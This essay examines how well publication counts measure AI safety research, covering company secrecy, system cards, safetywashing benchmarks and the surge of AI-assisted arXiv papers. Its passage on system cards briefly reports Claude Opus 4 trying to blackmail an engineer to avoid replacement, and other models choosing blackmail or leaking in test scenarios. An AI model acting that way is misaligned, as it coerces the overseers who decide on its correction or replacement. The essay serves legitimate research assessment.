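Public data can also be better evidence of a fall in a company's safety share than of a rise. If a company has become more secretive about capabilities and no less open about safety, its published safety share will rise even if the true share stays the same. A rise, like those Finke found at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is then very weak evidence that the true share rose. A fall is stronger evidence, because the true share must have dropped by enough to outweigh the change in policy. The fall Finke found at Anthropic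 would be important evidence if the analysis had included the company's alignment blog.

A company could settle the matter without revealing any secrets by reporting how many safety projects and how many other projects it finished each year, and how many of each it published. Outsiders would have to trust how the company classified its projects, unless an auditor checked.

### Safety research that companies withhold

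The argument so far assumes that companies publish most of their safety work. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all of its safety work, but outsiders can't check this because they have no list of its completed projects. There are signs that OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave some safety research, or closely related research, unpublished.

Some safety research is commercially valuable. Anthropic says that techniques for making models better aligned are often economically valuable, so competitors would want them. OpenAI credited GPT-4's alignment training with making the model more factual and better at behaving as intended. It named the general technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but withheld the training method, among other details. A rule meant to protect a company's capabilities research can therefore cover alignment methods too. The commenter on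 Finke's analysis thought many companies were still good at publishing commercially useful safety work, which would limit the problem.

Companies also share safety information privately. Sutskever said OpenAI gave information to universities and research institutions to help them develop safeguards. OpenAI also planned to give more technical details of GPT-4 to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This sharing may make AI safer, but a count of papers doesn't include it.

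Reputation is a third reason to keep findings private. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such work counts as safety research if the weakness is that anyone can trick the model into giving dangerous advice, but not if the model is just poor at mathematics. Finke also knew safety researchers at DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish, though this is second-hand and doesn't show how many papers were involved.

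The disputes at OpenAI that became public were mostly about policy and economics. Miles Brundage, who led the company's team on preparing for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 after problems over research he wanted to publish, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. (Toner was also one of the two researchers who counted safety papers by citation cluster.) The paper was still published, so the incident is evidence of pressure rather than of a missing publication.

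In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as estimates of the jobs it could replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting from real research towards promoting its employer. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports that WIRED had four sources and that OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

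Most safety counts would leave out research on jobs, so this dispute has little direct effect on them. It matters because the same motive could apply to safety research. For example, a finding that a company's chatbot encourages delusions would embarrass the company at least as much as a forecast of job losses.

Withholding safety work lowers the published safety share, counteracting the effect of withholding capabilities work. In the earlier example, 10% of a company's research is on safety, and it publishes 20% of the rest. If it publishes 80% of its safety research, safety makes up 31% of its published work. That share falls to 18% if it publishes 40% of its safety research, and to 5%, half the true figure, if it publishes 10%. The last case seems unlikely for any of the three leading developers, given how much safety research they publish and that two of them have openly said they treat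 it differently. But it may be realistic for particular subjects, such as harm from a company's own products.

Selective publication also affects what readers learn from the papers that do appear. If a company tests ten safeguards, finds that four fail and publishes only the successes, it publishes six papers instead of ten. More importantly, readers learn only about the safeguards that worked.

### The effect on worldwide and conference figures

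Company secrecy matters much less for estimates of safety's share of all AI research. Authors from private companies contributed to only 7% of AI articles between 2017 and 2022 (about 94,000 of 1.34 million), according to ETO's *Research Almanac*. If companies had kept as many papers secret as they published, and none of the secret papers were about safety, including them would lower a worldwide safety share of 2.5% to about 2.3%. Mistakes by ETO's classifier could easily have a larger effect. The yearly share in ETO's first release also nearly doubled before Google and OpenAI tightened their policies in 2023, so those changes cannot have caused the rise.

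Companies are more prominent at the leading machine-learning conferences, but secrecy cannot explain the rise there either. Secrecy could raise safety's share only by reducing the number of papers on other subjects, and at the three conferences that the AI Safety Research Tracker covers, that number grew from about 6,500 in 2023 to about 11,500 in 2025. If companies had published another 2,000 papers on other subjects at these conferences in 2025, safety's share that year would have been 5.2% instead of 6.1%.

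Company secrecy may also affect safety's share indirectly, by changing what academics study. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti that the lack of openness had put a damper on academic research. University researchers who cannot see how the best models are built can still test how they behave, for instance by trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and many such projects count as safety research. If secrecy has pushed academics towards this work, it has raised safety's real share of university research, not only its published share. Surveys of people who recently started writing safety papers could show how often this happened.

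## What do publication counts miss?

Even if every company published all its results, a count of papers would leave out safety work that appears in other forms. A four-page note also counts the same as a year's work by a large team, and the count doesn't measure whether a paper made any AI system safer. AI tools have made papers much easier to write in the past two years, so the number of papers in a field is now a worse measure of the work that went into them.

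### Safety work that is not a paper

ETO's corpus covers only journals, preprint servers and similar venues, and the conference counts cover even less. Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research in 2022 and found three times as many Alignment Forum posts as arXiv papers. Many posts are shorter and less finished than a paper, so this ratio overstates how much research the papers leave out.

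Publication counts miss system cards, which report how a developer tested a new model, because they aren't papers. The Future of Life Institute leaves them out of its count too. System cards are some of the longest safety documents that companies publish. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 100 pages. It covers whether the models could help someone acquire a biological weapon, whether they pursue hidden goals, and whether their own welfare might matter. In one invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used similar scenarios to compare 21 models, and found that Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. A count can include this comparison because it was published as a paper.

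Publication counts miss a large share of the work on some subjects. Silva and Oduro found very few conference papers mainly about dangerous-capability tests, scheming or AI welfare, but Anthropic's card covers all three. Counting each card as a paper could overcount this work, though, because a developer that releases five models in a year may write five cards that mostly repeat the same tests.

Publication counts also miss tools and policies. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic's, using as examples two tools and the companies' policies on dangerous capabilities. The tools are OpenAI's Aardvark, which looks for security flaws in software, and Anthropic's Petri, which probes models for misaligned behaviour. Safety engineering inside a product, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, may leave no public document.

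All this makes the number of safety papers a low estimate of the amount of safety work. The effect on safety's share of AI research is less clear, because capabilities work also takes other forms, including code, training runs and models. Alignment researchers post on forums unusually often, so paper counts probably understate their share of research outside companies. Inside companies, paper counts could easily overstate safety's share, since many engineers improve products without writing papers.

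Leaving out workshop papers matters less, because both safety and capabilities researchers write them. Many also become conference papers later, so including them would count some projects twice.

### Papers of very different sizes

Finke called treating every output as an identical unit the biggest fault of the analysis. An invented company that publishes ten papers in a year shows how much this can matter:

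| | Papers | Authors per paper | Total authors | Months per author | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Ordinary capabilities papers | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Report on a new model | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| **Safety share** | **40%** | | **9%** | | **25%** |

Safety makes up 40% of the papers but only 9% of the authors, because one non-safety paper, a report on a model, has a hundred authors. Many of them may have worked on the model only briefly. If each spent a month on it, safety accounts for 25% of the working time. Author lists don't show how long anyone worked, so weighting papers by their number of authors can replace one error with another.

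Dividing a paper among its authors' employers, as Strauss and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because the fractions still add up to one paper. Counting person-months would be better, but it would leave out computing power, and training the new model might use more computing power than the other nine projects combined. Reports with very long author lists are mostly about new models, so counting papers probably overstates safety's share of the effort at the leading companies.

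The accuracy of a count also depends on how a company publishes. Finke thought that the safety share of papers in Google DeepMind's index was closer to the share of researchers' time spent on safety than the safety shares of OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts were.

Weighting papers by citations measures how much other researchers use them. It gives little weight to papers that nobody reads, and it raises safety's share, since safety papers average more citations than other AI papers. It also favours older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. ETO adjusts for this by giving each article a citation percentile among all articles from the same year. But the comparison covers every subject, so a typical paper in a heavily cited field will rank higher than an equally good one in a less cited field.

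Citations also don't show why people cited a paper. For example, many people who cited OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions probably wanted to make chatbots more useful, not safer.

### Does safety research make AI safer?

A safety paper can describe a technique that also makes models more capable. It can also report progress on a safety test when models would have improved on that test anyway as they became more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the second problem. Its title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

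They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results of each test on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's scaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

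Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result always meant a safer model. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
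| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions (also used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
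| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first five benchmarks correlate with capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability or computing power, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

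The figure of half applies to benchmarks, though, and the share of papers could be different. The study left out interpretability, the largest safety subject at the leading conferences, because that subject had no well-established benchmarks. A paper can also use one of these benchmarks well, for example by testing two methods on the same model, which makes it less likely that the better score comes from a difference in general ability. Ren and colleagues replied that norms for such comparisons are weak, and that once a benchmark is popular, people will raise their scores by using more capable models.

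Capabilities research may get a safety label because people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety, because companies want to look responsible, or because researchers want grants. Each of these would add papers to a safety count, especially one based on titles and abstracts.

Later tests partly support the 2024 findings. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after quality checks. On benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, a model's rank was more closely related to its rank on capability tests than to its rank on other benchmarks for the same concept. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour, which is the opposite of safetywashing, since a company could not improve those scores just by building a stronger model. Benchmarks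 for refusing harmful requests, and for refusing harmless ones too often, did measure something distinct from capability.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

Wang and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents, and their results show how much a benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on the scoring. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records has a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone has a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested just nine models, and it fell as they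 added more. The 2024 study had only 26 chat models, so some of its individual correlations could also change a good deal with a larger sample.

Paper counts are probably too high as a measure of research that makes AI safer than it would otherwise have become, though nobody has estimated by how much. Some research without a safety label also helps, because more capable systems cause fewer accidents of some kinds, but they can do more damage when people misuse them.

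### Late records and missing Chinese papers

The latest two years of ETO's data may be incomplete, and ETO keeps adding papers from earlier years, so a growing field can appear to level off or shrink.

The safety share changes only if safety papers are indexed faster or slower than other papers. Suppose that 3% of a year's AI papers are about safety, and that the index so far contains 90% of those but only 75% of the rest. The measured share would be 3.6%, and it would fall to 3% as the missing papers were added. ETO could check for this by publishing the share for a single year, such as 2022, as measured in each release.

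Missing Chinese papers are a more lasting problem. ETO has lost access to some China-based journals, so changes in China's numbers between releases may partly reflect which journals it could obtain.

Missing Chinese papers probably have little effect on the worldwide share. Suppose the corpus lacks 200,000 Chinese AI papers from 2019 to 2024, and 1.5% of them are about safety, the same share as in the Chinese papers it does have. Adding them would lower the worldwide share from about 3.0% to 2.9%. They would affect comparisons between countries much more. China would gain 3,000 safety papers, cutting the American lead from about 5,100 to about 2,100. Papers in Chinese journals could have a different mix of subjects from the Chinese papers in international indexes.

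### Papers that AI helps to write

Submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make research faster and easier. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while submissions to the other sections combined about doubled. 闻乐 also reports that arXiv has complained about thin papers and "salami" papers, which split one project into several submissions.

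Not all of the additional papers are AI-written, since a researcher may use a language model only to correct English or write code. But in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) used two detection methods and found a substantial rise in machine-generated text on arXiv. Such text was more common in review articles than in other papers, but the other papers accounted for almost six times as many machine-generated papers because there are far more of them.

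arXiv has responded with several rules:

- Since 2025, authors of computer-science review articles have had to prove that a journal or conference has accepted them. The Decoder reports arXiv's view that many such articles were little more than annotated bibliographies.
- Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).
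- Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit only two papers a month, and rejected papers use up the allowance.

The monthly limit did not reduce total submissions at first. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions per day rose by only about 1% from September, which is a day shorter, but one month of data is not enough to tell whether growth has slowed.

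These rules can change a safety count even if researchers don't change what they do. Antoniak estimates that the rule on review articles could cut arXiv's Computers and Society section by half. That section includes a lot of work on AI ethics and policy, so a safety count that covers those subjects could fall because of the rule. Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that the monthly limit ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time volunteer moderators have, rather than to how much science people are doing.

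Publication counts also become a worse measure of effort when papers take less work to write. If an author can now produce in a few days a paper that once took months, a thousand papers could represent far less work than before. Safety's share of papers stays the same if every kind of research speeds up equally, but it changes if some kinds speed up more. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, five of them working on safety, and each writes two papers a year. Safety's share is then 5%. If AI tools let the safety researchers write six papers a year and everyone else four, it rises to 7.3%, although the number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

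Safety research could speed up more than average, because a language model can write test questions for a chatbot, run them and describe the results. But much capabilities research also consists of running tests on a computer, and nobody has measured which of the two fields is speeding up faster. Papers produced faster aren't necessarily worse. Avasthi argues that work with AI tools is still human science, since people choose the questions and judge the results. If so, publication counts could still be a fair measure of how many findings a field produces, even though they no longer measure effort well.

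Peer review gives conference counts only some protection, because the number of accepted papers still grows with submissions. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions every year since 2019. ETO's latest figures end in 2024, before most of the recent surge, and later releases will be harder to interpret. It would help to count the different people who write safety papers each year, since AI tools can help a researcher write more papers but don't add researchers, though this count would still include people who contributed very little.

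### Why people still count papers

Papers are public, unlike most other indicators of research priorities. A company decides whether to reveal how much money, staff and computing power it gives to safety, and what it counts as safety. With papers, outsiders can choose the definition and apply it consistently to every organisation.

Someone who prefers a different definition from Silva and Oduro's can also apply it to past research by reclassifying the same 69,290 papers, which go back to 2020. Outsiders can't do this with a company's old budgets, because they don't have the list of projects the money paid for.

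Other people can repeat a paper count and find mistakes, as commenters did when they noticed that Finke had missed Anthropic's alignment blog. Finke considered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the same exercise. The index covers more than papers, but its grades depend on a panel's judgement, which is harder for outsiders to reproduce. Not every paper count is fully repeatable, though. ETO, for example, can't release its corpus because some of the data is commercially licensed.

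Paper counts also measure change better than they measure levels. If a count misses half of all safety work every year, its total is wrong by a factor of two but its growth rate is right. This holds only if the error stays about the same from year to year, which was more reasonable to assume before language models could draft papers. ETO's finding that safety's yearly share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 is based almost entirely on papers from before then.
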